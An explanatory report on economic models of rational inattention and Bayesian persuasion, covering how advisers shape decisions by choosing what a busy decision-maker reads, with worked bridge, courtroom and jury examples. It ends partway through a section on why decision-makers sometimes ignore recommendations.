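# Attention management: how advisers steer decision-makers who cannot read everything

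## What rational inattention and persuasion mean

Attention management means steering a decision by choosing what a busy person reads before making it. Suppose an official has one hour to decide whether to close a bridge. On her desk are a hundred pages: inspection logs, traffic counts, a letter from the mayor and conflicting opinions from two engineers. An adviser chose those pages from several thousand, put them in order and wrote the summary on top. Even if every page is accurate, the adviser has considerable influence over whether the bridge closes, because he helped determine which facts she would reach before the hour ran out.

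In this report, the adviser chooses what information to make available, and the decision-maker reads some of it and then acts. The adviser may be a civil servant, a lobby group, a seller or a computer program that sorts and summarises information, and may have different goals from the decision-maker. In economic theory, rational inattention describes how someone with limited attention chooses what to learn, while Bayesian persuasion describes how an adviser chooses what to reveal. Neither covers the whole problem, because the basic theory of rational inattention has no adviser and the basic theory of persuasion assumes that reading takes no effort.

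### Who pays for information

Economists who write about this subject still like to open with a talk by Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie-Mellon who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Simon observed that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the comparison behind this point. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female. As rabbits multiply, lettuce soon becomes scarce, and somebody has to decide which rabbits get to eat.

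Most of the cost of a document therefore falls on its readers. Simon told his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Organisations tend to overlook this cost. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, highlights Simon's story of a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the foreign minister and the other recipients could read the extra messages.

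Simon's remedy was to filter information. He argued that a new office or computer system saves attention only if it takes in more than it gives out. *Information and Attention*, a later commentary on the talk, quotes his conclusion for designers that the crucial question about such a system is how much information it keeps away from everyone else.

That leaves open whose purposes the filter serves, and the other speakers on Simon's panel worried more about this than he did. Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, remarked that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by giving them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist at Harvard, wanted organisations to tolerate some redundancy, so that a single bottleneck could not keep a relevant fact from everyone. The formal models came decades later and require more exact terms.

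### Beliefs, signals and garbling

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right action depends. For the official, it is whether the bridge is sound or unsound. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she gives to the states before she reads anything, say 50% sound and 50% unsound. A *signal* is a rule, fixed by the adviser in advance, that determines which message goes out in each state, possibly with some randomness. An inspection that reports the bridge's true condition 90% of the time and a standing policy of forwarding only the alarming letters are both signals. After she takes in a message, she revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on new evidence. The revised probabilities are her *posterior*. If the inspection report reads "unsound", her belief that the bridge is unsound goes from 50% to 90%.

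A reader's posteriors, averaged over all the messages she might receive, must equal her prior, and much of the theory of persuasion follows from this constraint. The inspection moves her to 90% half the time and to 10% the other half, which averages to the 50% she started with. So an adviser cannot shift a rational reader's beliefs in his favoured direction on average, but he can choose how they spread around that average. He can produce a few large jumps, many small ones, or a rare big fall that offsets a more frequent modest rise.

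*Garbling* turns a signal into a less informative version of itself. Reading only part of a report is one way to garble it. Suppose the official skims the inspection report so fast that a quarter of the time she comes away with the opposite of its finding. She is then right about the bridge's condition 70% of the time instead of 90% (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and her posteriors move only as far as 70% or 30%. The adviser can also garble the signal before it reaches her, by ordering a cruder test or writing a vaguer summary.

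For a person who can read everything without effort, a garbled signal is never better than the original, because she could always read the original and add the noise herself. When reading takes effort, that argument no longer holds, and withholding information can improve her decisions.

### Putting a number on attention

To charge someone for reading, a model needs a measure of how much she has learned. Nearly all the models borrow it from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is:

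H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over the states, p is the probability of each state, and base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has zero. For a 90/10 belief, the two terms are 0.137 and 0.332, which add up to about 0.47 bits. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 therefore removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

*Mutual information* is how much observing one thing reduces, on average, the entropy of beliefs about another. A careful reader of the inspection report ends up at 90/10 in one direction or the other, whatever the finding, so the mutual information between the bridge's condition and the report is also 0.53 bits. The official who skims the report ends up at 70/30, a belief with an entropy of 0.88 bits, so she has taken in 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the report's information about the bridge.

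Mutual information measures the expected reduction in uncertainty, averaged over all possible messages. Average uncertainty cannot rise, but a single message can leave someone less sure than before, as when a person who is 90% sure of something reads a good argument against it and falls back to 50/50. Mutual information also leaves out page count, prose style and difficulty. A one-line note and a hundred-page study that settle the same 50/50 question both remove one bit, though most officials would find the study more tiring to read.

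### Choosing what to learn

Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, built a theory of behaviour on this measure. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), he assumed that a person's actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel of finite capacity, like a telephone line that carries a limited number of bits per second. He was interested in macroeconomics, where prices respond to news more slowly than standard theory predicts, but the idea applies much more widely. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, explains that the whole internet may be available to us, but we process very little of it and choose which parts to process. A person who knows that she will make mistakes can still decide which ones to guard against.

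*Rational inattention* means choosing what to learn, and how much, by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort of attention. In the model, the decision-maker can study any aspect of the state at any level of detail, and the effort is proportional to the mutual information between the state and what she learns.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, a paper of 2015, solved this problem for someone who picks from a finite list of actions. Her best plan leads to choices that follow a simple formula:

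P(a|s) = P(a) exp(u(a,s)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b,s)/λ)

The left side is the probability that she takes action a when the state is s. The material payoff u(a,s) is what that action is worth to her in that state, before any deduction for attention. The parameter λ is the deduction for each unit of information, measured in natural-logarithm units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b open to her. P(a) is how often she takes action a across all states, and it captures how attractive the action looked before she read anything. Her own best plan determines P(a).

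Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsound, the right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and λ is 0.5. Since the two actions look equally good beforehand, P(a) is one half for both and cancels. The probability that she chooses correctly is then exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1), or 7.39/8.39, which is about 0.88.

She could be right more than 88% of the time, but the extra accuracy would not be worth the effort. At 88%, she takes in 0.33 units of information, and the effort subtracts 0.16 from her payoff, leaving about 0.72. Learning the truth for certain would subtract 0.35 and leave 0.65, while tossing a coin without learning anything would give her 0.50. If each unit of information takes twice as much effort (λ = 1), her accuracy drops to 73%, and if it takes half as much (λ = 0.25), her accuracy rises to 98%.

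The weights P(a) matter when her prior leans one way. Suppose she begins 70% confident that the bridge is sound, with λ still at 0.5. She closes the bridge in only 24% of cases. She leaves 96% of sound bridges open but closes only 70% of unsound ones. Her overall accuracy is still 88%, but most of her errors now occur when the bridge is unsound, the possibility she thought less likely. If she begins more than 88% confident that the bridge is sound, she does not open the file at all. Somebody who influences her prior, perhaps weeks before the file arrives, therefore affects what she will bother to find out.

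The list of options can similarly influence what a decision-maker chooses. Matějka and McKay show that adding a new option can make her more likely to choose one of the old ones, because it changes which questions are worth asking. Models in which she only has noisy preferences over the options cannot produce this effect.

The exponential form depends on measuring attention by entropy, and that measure needs its own evidence. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) worked out how other measures of information cost lead to other choice formulas. Some properties depend less on the measure. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that almost any model of costly learning implies that people respond more closely to the facts when the stakes rise or information becomes easier to get.

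Many theorists work with a wider family of costs, called *posterior-separable*, which Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) studied in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*. The cost of information is λ times the expected fall in uncertainty from prior to posterior, where uncertainty can be any measure that information lowers on average. Entropy is the leading example. Another is residual variance, the sum of p(1 − p) over the states, which is 0.5 when two states are equally likely and 0.18 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

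### A fixed capacity or a price

People often use "limited attention" to describe two different limits. In Sims's original model (2003), the decision-maker can take in a fixed number of bits, and reading up to that limit does not reduce her utility. In Matějka and McKay's model, every unit of information reduces her utility, so she stops when the next unit is not worth it.

The two models differ in how accuracy responds to the stakes. With a capacity of 0.53 bits and a 50/50 prior, the official is right 90% of the time whether the bridge carries ten cars a day or ten thousand. If she instead loses λ = 0.5 for each unit of information she takes in, doubling the value of a correct decision from 1 to 2 raises her accuracy from 88% to 98%, because she reads more.

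If a decision-maker's capacity for attention is fixed, an adviser can affect only what fills it. If she can give more attention by making more effort, the way he prepares the file also affects how much attention she gives it. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) shows what this means for an adviser whose interests match hers exactly. Showing her everything is always optimal if her capacity is fixed, since she can ignore whatever she does not need, but it is not always optimal if attention takes effort.

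An official who has an hour before noon can close the bridge file after ten minutes and return a phone call. It is therefore probably better to treat the hour as an upper limit than as a fixed capacity. The official decides how much of it to spend on the bridge by weighing the file against other uses of the time.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, rather than by paying people, threatening them or making the desired act easier. "Bayesian" persuasion adds the assumption that the decision-maker is fully rational. They know how the information came about and what the adviser wants, and they update their beliefs correctly. It is not obvious that an adviser could gain anything by persuading such a person.

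*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that an adviser can sway a decision-maker, with an example that nearly every later paper reuses. A prosecutor wants a conviction, whatever the truth. A judge wants the just verdict. She scores 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 otherwise, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, and the law requires him to report the full result.

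The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor does best by designing a partly informative investigation, which always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also points to guilt for three in seven innocent defendants.

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get reports that point to guilt. The judge knows that half of these 60 defendants are innocent, but she convicts them all because a 50% chance of guilt is just enough to convict. She acquits the other 40, certain that they are innocent. Nobody has told her anything false, yet she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

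The prosecutor cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3, so she can convict in at most 0.3/0.5 of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only limit a rational audience imposes, because for any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. The prosecutor reaches the 60% limit by raising the judge's belief to exactly 0.5 when she convicts and letting it fall to zero when she acquits, since an acquittal hurts him equally at any belief below 0.5.

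The investigation gives the judge information but doesn't make her right more often. If she acquitted everyone without looking, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about the 40 defendants she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. She learns about 0.28 bits, out of the 0.88 that knowing the whole truth would give her. If reading the report took any effort, she would have no reason to read it.

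The courtroom example generalises. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser gains from persuasion whenever he has some news he would like to share and the decision-maker clearly prefers one option at her prior. Slightly bad news then does him no harm, because it doesn't change her choice, and he can use it to balance good news that does. How much he should reveal depends on how his payoff varies with her belief. If it rises at an increasing rate, he gains from spreading her beliefs as far as possible, so full disclosure (a signal that reveals the state completely to anyone who reads all of it) is best for him. He does best to reveal nothing if it rises at a decreasing rate. They also found that bringing the two parties' interests closer together can reduce how much information passes between them, contrary to what earlier work on strategic communication had suggested.

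### Commitment and cheap talk

All this depends on *commitment*, the adviser's ability to choose the signal before he learns the state and to stick to it. The prosecutor chooses his tests and must then hand over the results, whatever they are.

Without that commitment, the prosecutor could look at the findings first and then say whatever he liked. He would announce "guilty" every time. Knowing this, the judge would ignore him, still put the probability of guilt at 30%, and acquit everyone. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages from an adviser who has no commitment, when the messages can't be verified and sending them has no direct consequences for the adviser. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model of it in 1982. Cheap talk can still carry some information when the two parties' interests overlap, but the prosecutor's and judge's interests don't overlap enough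 for it to produce any convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that commitment is a strong assumption but argue that it is weaker than it looks. Sometimes the law imposes it, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Sometimes procedures impose it. Researchers who want to publish a medical trial in a major journal have to register its design before they enrol anyone, and a school that adopts coarse grades applies them to every student. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that letting the adviser hide results need not change the outcome, as long as he cannot forge them and the decision-maker knows which investigation he ran. Where commitment fails, the payoff they calculate for the adviser is still an upper bound, because no other way of communicating gives him more.

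The official with the bridge fits these standards only in part. She may know her adviser's habits well, in which case his reputation acts as a kind of commitment. But she probably doesn't know what was in the several thousand pages he left out, or what rule he used to choose them.

### Reading the file or making one's own inquiries

When information is costly, it matters a good deal who bears the cost and for what. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) places it on the adviser, whose cost of investigating is proportional to the uncertainty the investigation removes. The judge still reads the prosecutor's report at no cost, so the model does not address her attention. At a moderate cost, it is no longer worthwhile for the prosecutor to prove anyone's innocence beyond doubt, and convictions fall from 60% to 43%. At a high cost, he does not investigate, and the judge acquits everyone.

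The decision-maker can also bear a cost. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021), she reads the adviser's message for free and can then acquire further information of her own at a cost, whereas in Bloedel and Segal's model, taking in the adviser's message is itself costly.

It takes effort for the official to call an engineer she trusts, and also to read as far as page 60 of the adviser's file. An adviser who worries that she will make the call has to consider that she could find out what he left out. When the file is her only source, she can't learn what is missing from it, and she may not read everything that is there. The adviser can take that into account when he decides how long to make the file and what to put on top.

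## Models of a well-meaning adviser who withholds information

Suppose the adviser only wants the official to make the right decision about the bridge. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) found that when reading takes effort, it can still be a mistake for him to give her everything he has and let her skip what she doesn't need.

### Who wants what

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, model an adviser and a decision-maker who both care about the material payoff. Their interests differ only because the decision-maker also cares about the effort that attention takes, which the adviser ignores. The paper compares the adviser to a teacher who cares how much her student learns, or a doctor who cares whether a patient makes the right medical decision.

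Like the prosecutor, the adviser commits to a signal in advance. The decision-maker sees which signal he has chosen and decides how closely to read it. She can read all of it, none of it or any garbled version. She has no other source, so the adviser's choice of signal sets an upper limit on what she can learn.

The decision-maker's attention cost in this model depends on how much her beliefs about the state change, whereas in Bloedel and Segal's model it comes from working out which message the adviser sent.

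The adviser loses nothing by considering only signals that the decision-maker will read in full. If she would blur some distinction in the file, he can blur it beforehand, and she ends up with the same beliefs. His task is to find the most useful signal among those she will read in full.

### One issue or several

Lipnowski and colleagues proved in 2020 that full disclosure is the best policy in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs and attention costs, if and only if there are just two possible states, which they describe as an environment with one issue.

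When the only unknown is whether the bridge is sound, information can only help the official judge that. If the adviser removes part of the file, the official has no other aspect of the state to study with the effort she saves, so at best she decides as well as before.

Suppose the bridge may be sound, have a worn deck or have cracked foundations. The official must now choose what to learn about as well as how much to learn. She may pick the distinction that is most useful for the effort it takes and neglect another that also matters. If the adviser withholds some of what she would have read, the neglected distinction can become worth her attention.

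A single topic can contain more than one "issue". The load a bridge can bear is a single number, but if it can take three values, she can ask both whether it is high or low and whether it is near the middle. Most real decisions depend on a state with more than two possible values, so the theorem rarely guarantees that full disclosure is best. For these decisions, it establishes only that withholding helps for some payoffs and attention costs. The first paper gave a condition for when to withhold something, and the second worked out what to withhold in a simpler model.

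### What she will bother to tell apart

Suppose the official now has to revise the bridge's weight limit. The state θ is −1 if the limit should go down by one step, 0 if it should stay where it is and 1 if it should go up by one step. She can choose any change a between −1 and 1, and her material payoff is

u(a,θ) = −(a − θ)²

An error of a whole step therefore loses her 1, and an error of half a step loses her 1/4. She does best to choose the average of the three states, weighted by her probabilities. (In the version that Lipnowski and colleagues use, a student answers exam questions whose correct answers are true, false or uncertain, and scores more the closer he gets.)

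The attention cost is also quadratic:

C = κ × the average of Σ(ν − μ)²

Here μ is the prior probability of a state and ν is its posterior probability. The sum is over the states, and the average is over the messages she might take in. The parameter κ scales the cost of attention. This cost is posterior-separable, with residual variance as the measure of uncertainty. If the three states are equally likely, learning the true state with certainty has a cost of 2κ/3.

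Lipnowski and colleagues compare two distances to determine which messages she will tell apart. The *choice distance* between two messages is the difference between the actions they lead to. The *psychological distance* is √κ times the straight-line distance between the beliefs they lead to, or √κ × √Σ(ν − ν′)². She tells two messages apart only if the choice distance is at least as large as the psychological distance. Otherwise, she saves effort by treating them as one.

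With quadratic payoffs and costs, the comparison comes out the same way everywhere on the line between two beliefs, so she has no reason to separate them halfway. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that it is enough to line the messages up by the action they lead to and compare each with the next. If every neighbouring pair passes the test, she reads the whole signal. (The result applies to signals without redundant messages, and the adviser never needs any others.)

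Distinguishing "raise the limit" from "lower the limit" moves her action by two steps, while distinguishing "raise the limit" from "leave it alone" moves it by one. The straight-line distance between the beliefs is √2 in both cases, so learning the direction changes her action twice as much for the same attention. Once κ exceeds 0.5, √κ × √2 is greater than 1, and distinguishing "leave it alone" from either change is no longer worth the attention. She keeps learning about the direction until κ reaches 2.

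Suppose the three states are equally likely, κ is between 0.5 and 2, and the adviser discloses everything. The official learns which way the limit should move if it should move at all, but ignores whether it should move. She still assigns a one-third probability to state 0 whatever she reads, so she hedges by moving the limit two-thirds of a step up or down. If the state is 0, she is equally likely to move it either way.

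The file in front of her always contains the exact answer, but she is off by one-third of a step when the state is −1 or 1, and by two-thirds when it is 0. Her expected loss is (2/3)(1/9) + (1/3)(4/9) = 2/9, or about 0.222.

### Downplaying and exaggerating

The adviser can do better by giving her a report that is slightly wrong in a way she knows about. Lipnowski and colleagues show that the best signal always takes one of a few simple forms. He *downplays* the state if he sometimes reports an extreme state (−1 or 1) as 0 and otherwise reports the truth. He *exaggerates* if he reports extreme states truthfully but reports 0 as one of the extremes. In *separating exaggeration*, he always picks the same extreme, say 1, so a report of −1 remains completely reliable.

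The best form depends on κ, and there are four thresholds. The lowest is always 0.5 and the highest is always 2. When the two extreme states are equally likely and the middle one has prior probability μ₀, the two in between are

κ₂ = 2/(¾(1 + μ₀)² + 1) and κ₃ = 2/(3μ₀² + 1)

When μ₀ is one-third, they are 6/7 (about 0.857) and 1.5. The table gives the expected loss in each range for three equally likely states.

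| Attention cost κ | Best signal | Loss with the best signal | Loss with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Full disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.857 | Downplaying: report up to 25% of extreme states as 0 | Rises from 0 to 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 0.857 to 1.5 | Separating exaggeration: report every 0 as 1 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Exaggeration: report some 0s as 1 and the rest as −1 | Rises from 0.167 to 0.222 | 0.222 |
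| Above 2 | Silence | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Downplaying leads to large but rare errors. Whenever the adviser reports an extreme state as 0, the decision-maker leaves the limit alone and is off by a whole step. The more effort reading takes her, the more often the adviser has to do this to keep her reading. When he has to misreport a quarter of extreme states, he does just as well by exaggerating, which leads to smaller but more frequent errors. If he reports every 0 as 1, she raises the limit by half a step whenever she reads "1" and is off by half a step two-thirds of the time.

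As κ rises from 1.5 to 2, the adviser has to divide the 0s more and more evenly between the two extremes. At κ = 2, the division is even and the decision-maker learns only the direction, as she would with full disclosure. Above κ = 2, she ignores whatever he offers.

### An example with κ at 0.6

At κ = 0.6, the best policy is to downplay. Let z be the probability that the state is 0 when the report reads "0", with the remaining probability split equally between −1 and 1. The possible errors on either side balance out, so she still leaves the limit alone after reading "0", and the choice distance between "0" and "1" remains 1. The squared psychological distance is κ(3z² + 1)/2. With a perfectly reliable report (z = 1), it would be 1.2, which is too large. It falls to 1 when z² = (2 − κ)/(3κ), which gives z = 0.882.

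To bring z down to 0.882, the adviser has to report about 6.7% of extreme states as 0. The decision-maker then reads the whole report, and her expected loss is two-thirds of 6.7%, or about 0.045. That is four-fifths less than the 0.222 she expected to lose when he told her everything.

The errors have two effects. They bring the beliefs after "0" and "1" closer together, so that telling them apart takes less attention. They also make her shortcut less reliable. With full disclosure, she could ignore the difference between 0 and the extremes and still get the direction right every time it mattered. With the errors, some cases in which the limit should go up are reported as "0". If she chooses between up and down at random after those reports, she will sometimes lower a limit that she should have raised. At exactly 6.7%, she is indifferent between the shortcut and reading everything, and by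 assumption she reads everything.

The decision-maker isn't deceived, because she knows the adviser's rule and that a report of "0" is right 88% of the time. But the rule has to be binding. Once the adviser sees that the state is 1 and his rule requires him to report 0, he would rather tell her the truth, since she is already paying attention. If she expected him to break the rule, she would treat the report as full disclosure and go back to her shortcut. Bloedel and Segal also found that commitment is valuable to an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests, because without it he would exaggerate.

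The adviser also has to know her attention cost, κ, fairly well, and nobody has measured it. Suppose he sets the misreporting rate at 6.7% because he thinks κ is 0.6, but it is 0.65. She goes back to learning only the direction, and the misreporting has made the report less reliable about that, so her expected loss is 0.280, compared with 0.222 under full disclosure. He can guard against this by misreporting about 10% of extreme states, which would keep her reading at either value of κ and lead to a loss of 0.067.

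### Whether the policy is benevolent

Lipnowski and colleagues call their adviser benevolent, and the decision-maker's choices improve, but she is worse off once her own effort is counted. The table shows the figures for κ = 0.6, and its last column adds the material loss and the attention cost.

| What she gets and how she reads it | Loss from the decision | Attention cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
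| Full disclosure, read in full | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Full disclosure, read as she prefers | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.356 |
| Downplayed report, read in full | 0.045 | 0.351 | 0.396 |
| Silence | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |

With downplaying, the decision-maker makes a much better decision but does more than two and a half times as much mental work. By her own weighing of the two, she is worse off, because her payoff net of mental effort falls by about 0.04, from −0.356 to −0.396.

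This is true of every example the model allows. She could learn anything in a restricted file from the complete one by ignoring what the adviser removed, so withholding can never raise her net payoff. If the adviser gave her effort as much weight as she does, he would always do at least as well by showing her everything and letting her choose, so the case for withholding depends entirely on his giving it less.

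The adviser doesn't have to ignore her attention cost completely. At κ = 0.6, he would still prefer the downplayed report to full disclosure as long as he counted less than about 82% of that cost as his own. When κ is only just above 0.5, the objection almost disappears. At κ = 0.51, he needs to misreport only 0.7% of extreme states, her expected loss drops from 0.222 to 0.004, and her net payoff falls by 0.004. The case for misreporting weakens as her attention cost rises. At κ = 1, separating exaggeration beats full disclosure only if he counts less than half of that cost.

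Whether "benevolent" is the right word depends on who bears the consequences of a bad decision. If the official sets the wrong weight limit, drivers and hauliers suffer for it. An adviser who gets her to work harder is benevolent towards them, and she is paid to do the work. The word fits a doctor less well, because a patient choosing her own treatment bears both the consequences of the choice and the effort of understanding it. If the doctor leaves things out so that she will study the rest more carefully, he overrides her judgement about how much effort her own health is worth. He might be right to do so, for instance if she is frightened and will later wish she had read more. But showing this would require an argument about patients' mistakes, and the decision-maker in this model doesn't make any.

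In practice, an adviser should probably try to make the file easier to understand before withholding information. If clearer writing lowered κ from 0.6 to 0.5, the official could read a complete and truthful report in full. The loss from her decision would fall to zero, and her total loss, including effort, would fall from 0.356 to 0.333. The model treats κ as fixed, so it can't be used to compare clearer writing with withholding.

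### Keeping evidence from a jury

Courts in common-law countries have withheld information from decision-makers for centuries. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The usual defence of excluding evidence is that jurors misjudge certain kinds of it and need protection from their mistakes. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham devoted much of an 1827 treatise to the drawbacks of the practice.

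Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, gave a defence of excluding evidence that works even if jurors are perfectly rational, as long as weighing evidence takes effort. In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was travelling faster than 50 miles per hour. She initially thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Her payoff is −100 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one.

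Two pieces of evidence are available. The easy one reveals whether the speed was below 20, and studying it lowers her payoff by 5. The hard one reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 50, and studying it lowers her payoff by 35. If she studies only the easy evidence, she gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time and her expected payoff is −35. If she studies only the hard evidence, she is wrong 10% of the time and her expected payoff is −45. Studying both would give her certainty and a payoff of −40, and studying neither would give her an expected payoff of −50. She therefore studies only the easy evidence.

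If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror examines the hard evidence, because this gives her a payoff of −45 rather than −50. As in the weight-limit example, the decision improves but the decision-maker is worse off: wrong verdicts fall from 30% to 10%, while the juror's payoff falls from −35 to −45.

More informative evidence can even lead to worse verdicts. Suppose the easy evidence reveals only whether the speed was below 10. The juror needs to know more, so she studies the hard evidence too and always reaches the right verdict. If the easy evidence also reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 20, the juror is satisfied with it, skips the hard evidence and is wrong 30% of the time. The judge can exclude this more informative evidence, but that only reduces the error rate to 10%. For the same reason, a jury that is better at interpreting evidence may give less accurate verdicts.

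Lester and colleagues also found that excluding evidence can't improve verdicts if all the pieces are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the others, and if studying one piece doesn't make the next one harder to study. Their example of complements is a trial over whether an American defendant belongs to the Yakuza, the Japanese mafia, some of whose members cut off a little finger as a penance. Japanese ancestry or a missing finger alone proves almost nothing, but together they are worth considering. A toll record and a parking ticket that both place a defendant's car in New York are substitutes, because a juror who has seen one learns little from the other.

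They suggest that this is why common-law courts exclude evidence in this way and continental European courts generally don't. When prosecution and defence each build a case, their evidence tends to overlap and compete for the jury's attention. An investigating judge who gathers all the evidence is more likely to assemble one coherent story. The explanation fits the pattern, but the two systems also differ in many other ways.

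The courtroom model also shows how much the 2020 theorem depends on its assumptions about attention. Lester and colleagues construct a case with only two states, guilty and innocent, in which the judge should still exclude some evidence. This is consistent with the theorem because Lipnowski and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can garble the file in any way she likes, and that the effort required depends only on what she learns about the state. A juror, however, must study each piece of evidence whole or ignore it, and each piece takes its own amount of effort. An easy, weak piece can then distract her from a hard, strong one even when she has only one yes-or-no question to answer. Real files come in documents and chapters, so full disclosure may be a mistake for one-issue decisions too.

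Lester and colleagues deny that their judge is paternalistic. A verdict affects the defendant, the victim and public trust in the courts, so they argue that society can reasonably treat a few jurors' fatigue as negligible by comparison. On this view, the judge is like an employer who wants more effort from a worker and has only one way to get it.

To support the assumption that weighing evidence takes effort, they cite psychological studies in which people thought harder when accuracy mattered more, and jurors made more use of complex evidence when someone explained it plainly. These studies make the assumption plausible, but they don't test whether excluding evidence improves verdicts. The existence of Rule 403 doesn't settle the matter either, because other models can justify the rule. *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* defends excluding some relevant evidence because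 it can mislead when a litigant who chooses whether to disclose it knows much more than the evidence seems to show.

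## Models in which reading the adviser's message is costly

If an official has no time to read a file, her adviser can write "close the bridge" on a single sheet. She still needs some attention to read the sheet, understand it and decide whether to act on it. In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) worked out what an adviser should write when the decision-maker has to make an effort to take in his message.

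Alexander Bloedel, an economist at UCLA, and Ilya Segal, an economist at Stanford, posted the first version of this paper in April 2018 under the title *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*. They presented slides on it in February 2019. A version is a chapter of Bloedel's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on inattention and inequality* (2021). The latest revision is from September 2021. Bloedel's list of papers, which includes a note from January 2026, gives no later version and no journal. The results below come from the 2019 slides and the 2021 revision. The examples apply the model to made-up numbers.

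### A yes-or-no decision

In the model in the 2019 slides, the decision-maker chooses whether to act. The state s is what she gains by acting, so it is positive when she should act and negative when she shouldn't. For example, s might be 12 if closing the bridge would prevent an accident, and −4 if it would only send lorries on a long detour. The absolute value of s is what she has at stake.

The adviser's payoff is α + βs when she acts and zero when she doesn't. The number α measures how much he wants her to act whatever the facts, and β measures how much he cares about her material payoff. An adviser with α = 0 and β = 1 shares her goals exactly, while one with α = 1 and β = 0 is like the prosecutor, who always wants a conviction.

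The adviser commits to a signal, and the decision-maker decides how closely to read it before she knows which message will arrive. Her attention cost is λ times the mutual information between the message and her perception of it. Since her choice depends only on the average value of s that a message implies, Bloedel and Segal label each message with that average, x. The formula from Matějka and McKay then gives the probability that she acts:

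p(x) = P exp(x/λ) / (P exp(x/λ) + 1 − P)

P is how often she acts across all messages. If P is one half and λ is 2, she acts on 88% of messages that imply a gain of 4 and on 99.8% of messages that imply a gain of 12. A small change in x affects her choice most when she is close to undecided, and hardly at all when she is nearly sure.

Because P depends on the whole signal, rewriting one message changes how the decision-maker responds to the others. The adviser therefore can't choose the best message by treating her reading habits as fixed.

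### Learning the state and tracking noise

Mutual information between the message X and the perception M splits into two parts:

I(X;M) = I(S;M) + I(X;M|S)

I(S;M) is what she learns about the state. I(X;M|S) is what she learns about the message beyond that, which is the noise in it.

An inspection report gives a bridge's true condition 90% of the time, and its two possible findings, "sound" and "unsound", are equally likely. The decision-maker must therefore process one full bit to learn the finding. Only 0.53 bits of that are information about the bridge. The other 0.47 bits come from the inspector's errors.

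In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, only learning about the state takes effort. A vaguer report is therefore easier to read, which is partly why the adviser can keep the decision-maker reading by deliberately reporting some extreme states as the middle one. When processing the message itself takes effort, random errors don't make a report any easier to read. A well-meaning adviser does better to merge whole ranges of states into one message, because the state then determines the message and the decision-maker has no noise to track.

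The more realistic cost depends on what the decision-maker is reading. Lipnowski and colleagues suggest that a cost on the message suits direct communication that someone has to decipher, while a cost on the state suits processing available data. A memo from the adviser would belong to the first kind and a stack of inspection logs to the second, though most files contain some of each.

The distinction also changes the adviser's problem. In Matysková's 2018 version of the model in which the decision-maker reads the message without effort and can then learn more at a cost, the adviser's best signal leaves her no reason to investigate further. In Bloedel and Segal's model, the adviser has to give her a reason to read his message at all.

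### Why she sometimes ignores a recommendation

When reading takes no effort, an adviser only needs to send a recommendation. He can replace any report with the name of the action it would lead to, and a rational decision-maker will follow it. Economists call this the obedience principle. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the best investigation therefore has just two results, which amount to "convict" and "acquit".

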